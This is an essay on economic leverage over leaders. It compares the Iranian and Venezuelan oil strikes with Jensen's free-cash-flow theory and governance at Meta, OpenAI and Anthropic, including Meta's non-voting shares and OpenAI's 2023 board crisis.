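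Before the strike, Venezuela produced about 3.1 million barrels a day. In Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez*, former PDVSA officials who supported the strike claimed that output had fallen to 340,000, half of it from other companies. They had a reason to exaggerate, but outside estimates were only somewhat higher. Sam Fletcher, a reporter for the same journal, quoted estimates of 500,000 from the rating agency Fitch and 400,000 to 600,000 from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

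PDVSA later valued the crude it failed to export between December and March at $8.34 billion, or about $70 million a day. The company used this figure against its staff, and it appears in an opinion piece in Diario La Región (2013) that defends them.

### Eighteen thousand dismissals

Chávez fired the strikers instead of holding the referendum they wanted. The usual figure of about 18,000 dismissals is sound. The risk consultancy RANE (2014) gives nearly 18,000, and the U.S. Embassy in Caracas' *Chavez to ILO* (2004) reports that a committee of the International Labour Organization gave more than 18,000. Lower figures mostly date from before the firings had finished. PDVSA had dismissed 12,300 people by the end of February 2003, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Venezuelan officials say they have program to improve PDVSA*.

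The share of the workforce dismissed is less certain, because estimates of the workforce's size range from 33,000 to over 40,000. GAO puts the share at about 40 per cent, and Human Rights Watch's *Organized Labor* puts it at close to half. Human Rights Watch also says the government ordered private oil companies not to hire the people it had dismissed.

Each side blamed the other for the dismissals. Former employees told GAO that they had planned to strike for only two or three days and that the government shut them out before they could return. Venezuelan officials accused them of sabotage. The ILO committee treated the stoppage as a general strike and deplored the dismissals, which it said were made without due process. PDVSA's president, Alí Rodríguez, defended at least 7,000 of the early dismissals as cost-cutting. He may have wanted a smaller workforce anyway, or he may have been trying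 to present an unwanted loss of staff as a benefit.

The restart relied on staff who had not joined the strike and on replacements. Within a week, the government put a new captain and a mostly new crew on one grounded tanker, the *Pilín León*, according to the left-wing newspaper The Militant. The National Guard arrested managers who tried to lock refinery gates.

Output recovered unevenly. In late February it reached 2.1 million barrels a day, then fell to 1.6 million within days because PDVSA could not find enough ships and its tanks were full, as Petroleum News' *Venezuela cuts oil production by 500,000 barrels a day* (2003) reported. By 20 March the company claimed to be producing about 3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuelan Oil Output Close to Normal After Strike* (2003). Many industry experts thought the government overstated production. But exports to the United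 States were back to about their old level by April, so PDVSA had clearly restored a large part of its output without the people it had fired.

### Output and control after the strike

The lasting damage took longer to show. GAO compared 2001, the last full year before the strike, with 2005, using US government estimates for total output. The table gives millions of barrels a day.

| Producer | 2001 | 2005 |
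|---|---|---|
| PDVSA | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Foreign companies | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Venezuela | 3.1 | 2.6 |

PDVSA's own output fell by more than a third, and new production by foreign companies offset about half of that drop. Venezuelan officials disputed these figures and said production had almost fully recovered. But the other sources GAO consulted also showed PDVSA producing less and foreign companies producing more.

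Losing experts can reduce output long after the pumps have restarted because old oilfields decline quickly without constant work. PDVSA's mature fields lost 20 to 25 per cent of their output a year. At 25 per cent, a field that produces 100 barrels a day will produce only 42 after three years without new wells and repairs to old ones. Venezuela averaged 66 active drilling rigs in 2001 and had only 12 at the height of the strike, and it still had fewer in 2005 than before the strike. Some experts told GAO that PDVSA had lost so much expertise that for a time it could not even issue invoices.

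The dismissals were only one cause. Experts also blamed underinvestment in maintenance since the early 1990s. The government spent about $5 billion of oil revenue directly on social programmes in 2005, money that PDVSA could otherwise have invested. RANE wrote in 2014 that the company had never fully recovered from the loss of experienced staff, but it also blamed the social spending and later nationalizations for keeping output below its earlier level.

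Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. As a rough illustration, if the dismissals caused a third of PDVSA's decline, they cut its output by 300,000 barrels a day. At $40 a barrel, that is about $4.4 billion of sales a year, so within two years the sales lost to the dismissals would have exceeded the $8.34 billion of exports lost during the strike and restart.

In return Chávez gained control of the company. Foreign oil executives told GAO that PDVSA had become highly politicized and slow to make decisions. The government kept a blacklist of former managers and technicians it would not rehire, even though it badly needed their skills. In 2006 it seized two fields from foreign companies that rejected its new terms.

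Chávez was also lucky with the oil price, which more than doubled between 2003 and 2006. A country that sells 16 per cent less oil at twice the price still earns about two-thirds more. This rise in the rent had nothing to do with the quality of PDVSA's staff, but it covered the cost of losing them. That makes it hard to say whether Chávez knowingly accepted the cost. His officials said they were training replacements as fast as they could, and they may have expected production to recover fully.

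### Why one leader fell and the other did not

Both strikes cut oil output by roughly four-fifths or more, so the size of the initial cut can't explain why their outcomes differed.

In both countries a minority of oil workers stopped most of the oil, and control-room staff, technicians and shipping workers mattered out of proportion to their numbers. The Tehran refinery kept running when 500 blue-collar workers struck. In Venezuela the storage tanks filled up even though many production workers apparently stayed on the job. But Chávez kept more than half of PDVSA's staff, including some with enough experience to restart the wells, whereas by early November the Iranian strike included both blue-collar and white-collar workers across the southern fields and refineries.

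PDVSA took roughly two to four months to replace enough people to restore most of its output, but years later it had still not replaced the expertise it had lost. The Iranian government never replaced enough strikers to restore output. Iran's production recovered in November 1978 because the strikers came back, which meant they could stop it again in December. Replacing 37,000 workers during a revolution would have been much harder than replacing 18,000 while the rest of the company kept working.

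In Iran, the navy was a poor substitute for the striking workers and damaged the equipment. Venezuelan troops mostly guarded sites and arrested people, and the government relied on civilians to produce the oil. Soldiers were useful in both countries because they could protect or coerce people who knew how to do the work. Foreign companies helped Venezuela more, since their extra output replaced part of what PDVSA lost.

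Allies may have mattered most. Students, teachers, bazaar merchants and clerics supported the Iranian strikers, and the government that might have dismissed them was collapsing. The Venezuelan strikers had allies too, including business owners and a large tugboat company, but Chávez was an elected president with supporters of his own. The Iranian strikers also tried to keep fuel flowing to households, though there were still shortages, while the Venezuelan strike disrupted petrol supplies and food distribution. A leader can more easily fire strikers whom much of the country blames for empty petrol stations.

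A simple extension of the withholding condition fits both cases. A leader weighs what he would give up by conceding against the income he would lose until he could replace the staff, plus any lasting loss. Both leaders refused to give up office even when it cost them $60 million or $70 million a day. Chávez could hold out because he had other people to run the wells and a rising oil price to cover the lasting loss, while the Shah had neither. The cases are relevant to whether staff at AI companies who threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's did in a letter of November 2023, would still have power over a leader who could replace them.

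## American oil companies in the 1980s and Meta: firms that pay for themselves

Striking oil workers could cut off income that a government was already receiving. A company's investors can usually withhold only new money, which the company doesn't need if it pays for its projects from its own earnings. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers of such companies escape scrutiny and tend to spend these earnings on growth that makes the company less valuable. He was trying to explain a wave of corporate takeovers, but his argument resembles rentier-state theory, with managers in place of rulers and shareholders in place of taxpayers.

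### Jensen's argument

The shareholders who own a company and the managers who run it may want different things. Jensen thought managers want their companies to grow beyond the most profitable size, because growth puts more resources under their control and their pay tends to rise with sales. Middle managers want growth too, because it creates senior posts they can be promoted into.

Competition normally limits waste, since a wasteful company loses business to cheaper rivals. It is a weaker check on a company that earns rents, because that company can waste part of its income and still survive. A company that has to raise money also faces bankers, analysts and investors, who examine its plans and decide what they will pay for a share in them. Managers who can fund a project internally avoid this examination.

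Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital, which is the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a company takes in $10 billion a year, its cost of capital is 10 per cent, and it has $4 billion of projects that will earn more than that. Its free cash flow is $6 billion. If the managers spend this on a business that earns 5 per cent, or $300 million a year, the purchase is worth only $3 billion to investors who can get 10 per cent elsewhere. The shareholders have lost $3 billion, and nobody outside the company had to agree. If the managers had needed to raise the $6 billion, investors who foresaw the return would have refused.

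The figure that companies publish as free cash flow is their cash from operations minus capital spending. If a company took in $10 billion from operations and spent $4 billion on good projects and $6 billion on bad factories, it would publish a figure of zero, even though it had $6 billion of free cash flow in Jensen's sense and wasted all of it. The published figure therefore cannot show whether managers are wasting money.

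Managers can return the cash through dividends or share buybacks, but a promise to keep paying dividends is weak because they can cut them later. Jensen thought debt was a stronger commitment because lenders who don't get paid can take the company to bankruptcy court. If the company in the example borrows heavily, gives the proceeds to shareholders and then owes its lenders $5 billion a year, the managers have only $1 billion left to waste.

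Share prices gave his argument some support. When companies issued debt in exchange for their ordinary shares, their share price rose by 21.9 per cent on average over two days. When they issued ordinary shares in exchange for their debt, it fell by 9.9 per cent. Interest payments reduce a company's tax bill, which could explain some of these changes, but prices also rose after swaps that had no tax effect.

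He made an exception for fast-growing companies with many profitable projects and no free cash flow. They have to go back to investors regularly anyway, so they need debt less to keep their managers in check.

### Why oil was his main example

The price of crude oil rose about tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and companies expanded because they expected it to keep rising. Then oil consumption fell, interest rates and exploration costs rose, and by the early 1980s the industry had too many refineries and too much oil in reserve. Profits were still high because existing wells were cheap to run and oil sold for far more than before, but a new well was often not worth its cost. The industry needed to shrink, yet in 1984 its ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 per cent of the total for 200 leading American companies.

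Managers kept most of this money and went on exploring. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric and a maker of office equipment. Jensen counts these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he attributes this partly to bad luck.

Investors seem to have considered the exploration wasteful. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration, while share prices in other industries tended to rise when companies announced more investment. One study of 30 large oil firms found that their spending on exploration and development in 1982–84 earned a pre-tax return of less than 10 per cent. Estimates of the value created by each dollar of this spending ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents.

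Takeovers then forced oil companies to pay out much of the cash. Shareholders gained more than $17 billion in total when Chevron took over Gulf, Texaco took over Getty and Du Pont took over Conoco. The merged companies took on debt, paid out capital and cut exploration. *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, a later paper by Jensen, reports that oil and gas made up 13.5 per cent of the stock market's value but 26.3 per cent of takeover activity from 1981 to 1984.

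Phillips and Unocal restructured to avoid being taken over, and Arco restructured voluntarily. The three companies bought back between 25 and 53 per cent of their shares, and their shareholders gained 20 to 35 per cent. Diamond Shamrock's market value fell 2 per cent on the day it announced that it would cut its dividend and raise its exploration budget.

Most of this evidence is about share prices, which reflect what investors expected rather than what happened. Managers may also have sincerely believed that oil would become expensive again. Shareholders can also gain at someone else's expense. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that some takeover gains came from breaking long-term understandings with employees. Jensen replied with a study of Michigan firms that found higher wages and employment after acquisitions, but he admitted that it mostly covered small firms.

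The threat of takeover depended on the law, and managers who are free of their investors' control may use politics to stay that way. Only 40 of the 3,300 US takeovers in 1986 were hostile offers made directly to shareholders, though Jensen thought that many of the friendly ones would not have happened without the possibility of a hostile one. The chief executives of the largest US corporations lobbied against takeovers, and by 1987 twelve states had passed laws restricting them.

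### Eleven companies that won lawsuits

Oil companies became rich because their product became more valuable, so it is hard to separate the effect of the cash from the effect of better prospects. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for companies that had received money without any change in their prospects. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits between 1980 and 1986. They kept only winners whose award was large compared with their income and unrelated to their current business, for example because it concerned a patent on a product they no longer made.

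Eleven companies were left, most of them small and doing badly. The market valued the median company at 52 cents per dollar of assets on its books, which suggests that investors saw little reason for it to expand. If its managers had been serving the shareholders, they would have paid out most of the award.

| What the companies did | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Acquisitions over four years | 101% |
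| Share buybacks over four years | 29% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Rise in long-term debt | 15% |
| Rise in yearly investment | 6% |
| Rise in dividends | 0% |

The rows do not add up to 100 per cent because each median is calculated separately and the companies also borrowed. The acquisitions are the strongest evidence for Jensen's argument. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. It sold two of its three new businesses within two years. UNC Resources moved from uranium into pilot training and turbine repair.

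In these buybacks, managers mostly used their companies' windfalls to buy out large shareholders who might have challenged or removed them. Berkey Photo paid an above-market price for its largest shareholder's 16 per cent stake, which the shareholder had been planning to raise to 45 per cent. At Howell, the chief executive's holding rose from 30 to 53 per cent of the shares.

Blanchard and colleagues also compared each company's value after three years with what it would have been worth if it had earned 10 per cent on its investment money. On the simplest of their three measures, the median company was $31 million worse off. On another, the median loss was close to zero, so the size of the waste is uncertain. The waste was clearly large at Pennzoil, which won $2.3 billion from Texaco after tax and fees. Its choices cost its shareholders more than $2 billion on all three measures.

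Not all of the money was wasted. Several companies used it to cover the severance pay and cleanup costs of closing loss-making operations. Jamesbury built a plant for new products, and its market value rose by more than the award, which suggests it had lacked the money for a good project. Blanchard and colleagues say their sample is too small for definite conclusions, and a study of struggling companies can't show what a successful company would do.

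They also found that the three companies that made no large acquisitions all merged with other firms within three years. A company with a lot of cash attracts buyers, so a manager who wants to stay in charge may do better to waste the money than to save it. This counts against takeovers as a remedy, as does the fact that some buyers will waste the money themselves.

Companies have paid out a great deal of cash since Jensen wrote. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a 2025 paper, reports that firms at the stage of distributing money to shareholders account for most of the value and earnings of listed companies. Jensen's theory may have been too pessimistic about managers, or investors and boards may have taken his advice. Either way, most large companies with free cash flow now return a lot of it without first facing a hostile bid, so a company that keeps the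 money is less typical than it was in 1984.

### Meta's votes and its income

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, lacks several of the checks that Jensen relied on. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owned 13.4 per cent of the company on 1 October 2026 but had about 60.6 per cent of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Class A shares have one vote each, and Class B shares, nearly all of which he owns, have ten. This voting control lets him elect the board, so nobody can take over Meta or replace its chief executive against his will.

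Advertisers supplied $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). For most of Meta's life as a listed company, advertising brought in far more than the company could spend, so Zuckerberg needed neither his shareholders' votes nor their money.

Meta's spending on Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, best fits Jensen's description. In the third quarter of 2026 the division had revenue of $443 million and an operating loss of $4.13 billion, so it spent about ten dollars for each dollar it earned. It lost $66.7 billion from 2022 to 2025. Zuckerberg owns 13.4 per cent of Meta's shares, so his part of the $19.2 billion loss in 2025 was about $2.6 billion, far more than a hired manager would lose by backing a bad project. Other shareholders bore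 the remaining $16.6 billion and had no say in it.

The losses do not prove waste, because research often loses money for years before it makes a profit. Meta's share price has risen more than 1,700 per cent since the company went public, against about 495 per cent for the S&P 500, so shareholders who trusted Zuckerberg's judgement from the start have done very well. Jensen's theory concerns cases where the leader is wrong and nobody can stop him.

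### The protest of 2022

Investors tried to stop Zuckerberg once. In 2021 he had renamed the company after the "metaverse", a network of virtual worlds where he expected people to work and play. In 2022 advertising revenue began to fall while spending kept rising, and by October the shares had lost more than half their value since the start of the year.

On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner, head of Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published an open letter to Zuckerberg. He asked Meta to cut staff costs by 20 per cent, reduce capital spending by at least $5 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Two days later Meta forecast that its costs would rise again in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day.

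In November Zuckerberg laid off about 11,000 people, 13 per cent of the staff, and in March 2023 he announced another 10,000 layoffs. Capital spending fell that year, and the share price nearly tripled. The table shows what happened next, using Meta's annual results and its forecast for 2026.

| Year | Capital spending | Reality Labs' operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $32.0 billion | $13.7 billion |
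| 2023 | $28.1 billion | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $39.2 billion | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $72.2 billion | $19.2 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $135–145 billion | $18–19 billion |

Gerstner got his staff cuts and, for a year, lower capital spending. He did not get his limit on metaverse spending, and Meta's metaverse losses in 2023 were more than three times that limit. The withholding condition would lead us to expect this if Zuckerberg cared more about virtual reality than about the size of the workforce, because he would then have given way on the requests he minded least.

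Investors could not outvote Zuckerberg, so something else must have made him listen. One possibility is his own fortune, nearly all of which was in Meta shares. Another is that Meta gives employees much of their pay in shares. Suppose an engineer expects 100 shares a year when the price is $300. If the price falls to $100, the company has to give her 300 shares to match her old pay, or risk losing her to a rival. A low share price therefore makes it expensive to keep staff, even for a company that never needs to sell shares to the public.

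Zuckerberg may also have concluded that Gerstner was right about the staff. Falling revenue would have been a reason to cut costs even without the letter. The episode shows that a leader with voting control can change course after a fall in the share price, but it is a single case, and several possible causes were present at once.

Recent falls in Meta's share price have not had the same effect. The shares dropped 11 per cent after the company's October 2025 results, and 9 and 8 per cent after two later sets of results, partly because investors disliked its spending plans. Capital spending still roughly doubled in 2026. Revenue was growing by 26 per cent this time, so Zuckerberg had less reason to doubt himself.

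### When advertising stopped being enough

By the autumn of 2026 Meta's operations no longer brought in enough cash to cover its investment. In the third quarter they produced $32.79 billion, while Meta spent $34.91 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment (Meta, 2026). That left a shortfall of $2.1 billion, compared with a surplus of $10.6 billion a year earlier. Management's forecasts to the board in May showed that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to Rijo (2026).

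Jensen's approval would depend on what the data centres earn, which nobody knows yet. Meta says that AI has already raised its advertising revenue, and that its newer AI products will take longer to earn a return. If both are profitable, Meta had no free cash flow in Jensen's sense and was one of his exceptions, a growing firm that has to ask investors for money. If they aren't, Meta spent its free cash flow and then raised more money to continue.

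In either case investors could again refuse to provide money. Meta turned first to lenders. It sold $30 billion of bonds in 2025 and $25 billion in April 2026, when buyers offered to take $96 billion (The Straits Times, *Meta eyes at least US$20 billion from potential bond offerings*, 2026). By November buyers of technology companies' bonds wanted better terms. Meta sold another $15 billion that month, paying 5.85 per cent on the part due in 2031 and 6.25 per cent on the part due in 2033 (The Business Times, *Meta raises US$15 billion in five-part US bond sale*). The rating agency Moody's gave the bonds a high rating, but S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit from stable to negative because of uncertainty about the company's spending.

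Meta's debt is still too small to restrain the company in the way Jensen had in mind. Meta owed $83.67 billion at the end of September, or about $99 billion with the November bonds. Even at 6 per cent, interest on the full amount would be about $6 billion a year, while Meta's operations brought in $97 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lenders can demand a higher interest rate on the next bond, but Meta is far from a default that would let them take it to court.

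The prospect of a lower credit rating pushed Meta towards selling shares. At the end of October it priced $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares, and it planned to gradually sell up to another $60 billion in a new class of non-voting shares. The new class led to a long dispute between Zuckerberg and his board.

### Bargaining over shares without votes

A committee of three directors negotiated with Zuckerberg for eight months and met 33 times. He told them that he would not support any large sale of shares that reduced his voting power. They settled on a new class of non-voting shares, Class C, and a plan to give shareholders one for each share they already held. Meta could then sell Class C shares to investors, and Zuckerberg could sell his own without losing any votes.

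In August Zuckerberg had asked for 20 new shares for each existing one, according to the shareholders' complaint described in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). With one new share for each existing one, half of his stake carries no votes, so he could eventually sell down from 13.4 to 6.7 per cent of the company and keep 60.6 per cent of the votes. With 20, he could have sold down to about 0.6 per cent. He would then have borne less than a cent of every dollar the company lost while still controlling how it spent its money.

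The committee called the request excessive and held him to one. It also limited how quickly he can sell his new shares, though he may sell a fifth of them, worth about $23.8 billion, at once. He agreed to stay in California for eight years, with some exceptions. The committee failed to get a "sunset" clause, which would have turned his Class B shares into ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold most of his stake.

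Meta explained the new class of non-voting shares largely by its need for money, but a rough calculation suggests that it could have raised a great deal by selling voting shares while Zuckerberg kept a majority of the votes. He has 3.4 billion of the company's roughly 5.6 billion votes. At $700 a share, close to the price in October, selling $300 billion of Class A shares would add about 430 million votes and reduce his share of the votes from 60.6 to about 56 per cent. If he also sold $20 billion of his own voting shares, to cover a proposed one-off wealth tax in California and the tax on the sale, he would still have about 54 per cent. Meta also pays staff in shares, which would reduce his percentage further over the years. Even so, the financing required non-voting shares mainly because he refused to use any other kind.

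Zuckerberg could refuse because the board thought it needed him. The committee considered it "critically important" that he stay in charge and keep managing Meta from California, but he was threatening to give up his home there because of the wealth tax. At a dinner in September, he told directors that he would put his house up for sale in four days (Mint, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*), and they then hurried to finish the deal. The directors had discussed resigning if he would not compromise, and their service was about the only thing they could withhold. Like a Gulf merchant, he could leave, but he also controlled the company.

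Meta's other shareholders could not have rejected the plan. On 20 October 2026, companies that hold shares for Zuckerberg's family approved it in writing with 56.1 per cent of the votes, so Meta held no meeting, according to its *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026).

Votes at annual meetings are similarly one-sided. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, sets out a shareholder proposal for the 2026 meeting that asks Meta to publish voting results separately for each class of shares. An earlier version, which would have started with the 2025 meeting, received 17.13 per cent of the vote, as recorded in PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. If Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of the votes and used them all against it, the proposal won at least 44 per cent of everyone else's. Investors have also asked for one vote per share, phased in over about seven years,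 which he can also vote down. The results cannot bind him, though they can embarrass him, particularly if Meta has to publish them by class.

### Courts, staff and rivals

Courts have done more than votes to restrain Zuckerberg. In 2017 the company dropped a similar plan for non-voting shares shortly before he was due to testify in a Delaware lawsuit brought by minority shareholders. In October 2026 shareholders sued there again, arguing that he had bullied the committee and that its members were not independent of him. They said his threat to leave California was empty because the tax would apply to anyone who lived there on 1 January 2026. By mid-November shareholders had filed ten lawsuits, led by California's teachers' pension fund and the Danish pension company PFA, according to Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* (2026). On 18 November Meta agreed not to issue the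 new shares until the court ruled.

These investors could stop him, at least temporarily, because a controlling shareholder has legal duties to the others that a judge can enforce. Their power doesn't depend on how much money they supply, and neither does state governments' power over Meta. In August the company agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims about teenagers' mental health. In October a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over data privacy, a ruling it plans to appeal.

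Staff have lost some of their power as a group. Meta had 66,775 employees in September 2026, 15 per cent fewer than a year before, while its revenue grew by 26 per cent, so revenue per employee rose by almost half. A few employees, though, probably have more power than before. The new shares are partly meant to retain the people Meta most wants to keep, and Zuckerberg could not easily replace a leading AI researcher who left for a competitor.

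Rivals restrain Zuckerberg less than Jensen's theory suggests. Jensen thought competition punishes waste, and a company that builds a poor AI model may well lose customers. But competition is also the main reason Meta gives for spending so much. The committee wanted Meta to raise money before Alphabet, OpenAI and others had used up what investors were willing to provide. A board that fears falling behind has little reason to tell its chief executive to slow down, and it becomes more afraid of losing him.

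The trial over the new shares is due to begin on 19 April 2027. If the shareholders win, Zuckerberg will have to sell voting shares, borrow more or spend less, and he has said he won't support a large sale of voting shares.

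## OpenAI since 2023: whom its leaders depend on

Unlike Mark Zuckerberg, whom nobody can remove from Meta against his will, Sam Altman could be dismissed in 2023 as chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He owned no shares directly, and a charity controlled the company. The charity's directors could dismiss him without asking any investor. They did so that November, but he had his job back within five days. Any later loss of accountability at AI companies has to be measured from this point, when a board could still dismiss a leader but could not make the dismissal last.

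### The dismissal and the letter

On Friday 17 November, four of the charity's six directors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, removed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

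By Sunday night the board had chosen a new interim chief executive. Microsoft had offered to set up a research team under Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people signed at first, and the total, including Sutskever, later passed 700 out of roughly 770. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

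More than nine-tenths of the staff were threatening to leave, so w in the withholding condition was about 0.9. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because they could leave together and continue much the same work, as a Gulf tribe could move its boats to another port. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. If the directors had refused, they would have kept their authority over the company but lost nearly all its staff.

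The staff used their power to restore a leader and to remove most of the directors who had tried to hold him to account. A leader who depends on his staff has to keep them willing to stay, but they may be willing to stay while the company harms other people.

OpenAI's staff may have sided with Sam Altman because the directors never showed them a good reason for dismissing him, rather than because they opposed oversight. An outside law firm, which finished its review in March 2024, concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or OpenAI's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Staff might have sided with the board if it had had evidence of danger.

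Two events in May 2024 better illustrate what staff can change. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. That month, journalists also revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the terms. Almost every employee had a personal reason to care about those agreements, and OpenAI gave up little by dropping them. It would have had to give up much more to put more attention into safety, and only a few people resigned over that.

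### What is known about OpenAI's money

OpenAI now employs several thousand people, most of whom joined after the letter. It has also become much more expensive to run. In November 2025 Altman said that he expected annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year, and that OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly on computing. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue. The commitments included $250 billion to Microsoft and a reported $300 billion to the software company Oracle. In September 2025 the press reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029.

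These figures are a year old, and no auditor has publicly confirmed them. Better ones are in the draft prospectus that OpenAI filed with the US securities regulator in June 2026, when investors valued the company at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). The filing was confidential, so the regulator can examine the accounts but the public can't. OpenAI had not decided when to list its shares and was weighing the advantages of staying private (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

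Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) quotes him calling it "ill-advised" while people were so worried about AI safety. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, still expected OpenAI to list by early 2027. Until it does, its leaders can choose their investors and decide what to tell them. But OpenAI has promised to spend many times its revenue, so it needs its investors far more than Meta needed its own when advertising still covered all of Meta's spending.

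### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's largest competitor, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its accounts are therefore the best public guide to the finances of a company like OpenAI. Most of the figures below come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The 2026 figures cover only part of the year, and auditors normally review such figures without fully auditing them. The figure for the proceeds of the share offering comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

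| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | 33.2 |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | 17.0 |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | 0.6 |
| Net loss, January to September 2026 | 104 |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | 131.8 |
| Anthropic's proceeds from the November share offering | 79.4 |
| Private sale of shares to six technology companies | 26 |
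| Commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | 895.4 |
| Part of those commitments due within 12 months | 69.8 |

Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of how much money it needs. The company had borrowed by issuing notes that lenders could convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, although it paid no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion. He put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. By that measure, customers had been covering the costs of the business as it then was.

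Anthropic's revenue does not yet pay for the business it has committed to build. At the third-quarter rate it takes in about $68 billion a year, which would roughly cover the computing bills due within 12 months and leave nothing for salaries. Its cash and the new money come to about $237 billion, enough to pay bills of that size for more than three years without any revenue. Anthropic's leaders can therefore ignore investors for some time, but another $826 billion falls due later, and to pay it they will need far more revenue or another large sale of shares or bonds.

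Investors had the most power just before they paid, and many of them were small. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for members of the public, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), and small shareholders rarely act together. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, adding that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve. Rentier-state theorists would recognise the reasoning, but would add that money makes it equally easy for a leader to resist pressure to be careful.

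### Who pays and who does the work

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came largely from individual ChatGPT subscribers, who can cancel easily but have no means of bargaining as a group. Anthropic earns much of its money from large business customers. Five of them supplied 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on Anthropic's prospectus. One of these customers could withhold about 5 per cent of revenue on average, which might win it a lower price or a special contract. All five together could do serious damage, but they would need to want the same thing.

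The report in newmoney also gives Anthropic's revenue per employee over the previous 12 months as $6.6 million, which implies a staff of roughly 3,000 to 5,700, depending on when the 12 months ended. After adjusting for inflation, that revenue per employee is roughly ten times what Iran's oil industry brought in per worker in 1978. Revenue isn't rent, and much of Anthropic's goes straight to the owners of data centres. Still, an employee who leaves an AI company could deprive it of far more revenue than an Iranian oil worker could, unless the company can replace him.

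Anthropic's staff can also afford to leave. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, but employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. An engineer who dislikes a decision can then quit and live on the proceeds, though employees who have not yet earned all their shares still have a reason to stay. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors. If that works, Anthropic would gradually need all of these people less.

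### OpenAI's profit cap and foundation

Both companies' founders thought money might corrupt them, and they created legal limits in advance. When OpenAI's charity set up a company to raise money in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the charity.

The cap limited investors' profits but not what Altman could do. It never took effect, because OpenAI never made profits large enough to trigger it. Investors then got rid of it by using their power to withhold money. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

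OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors held the rest.

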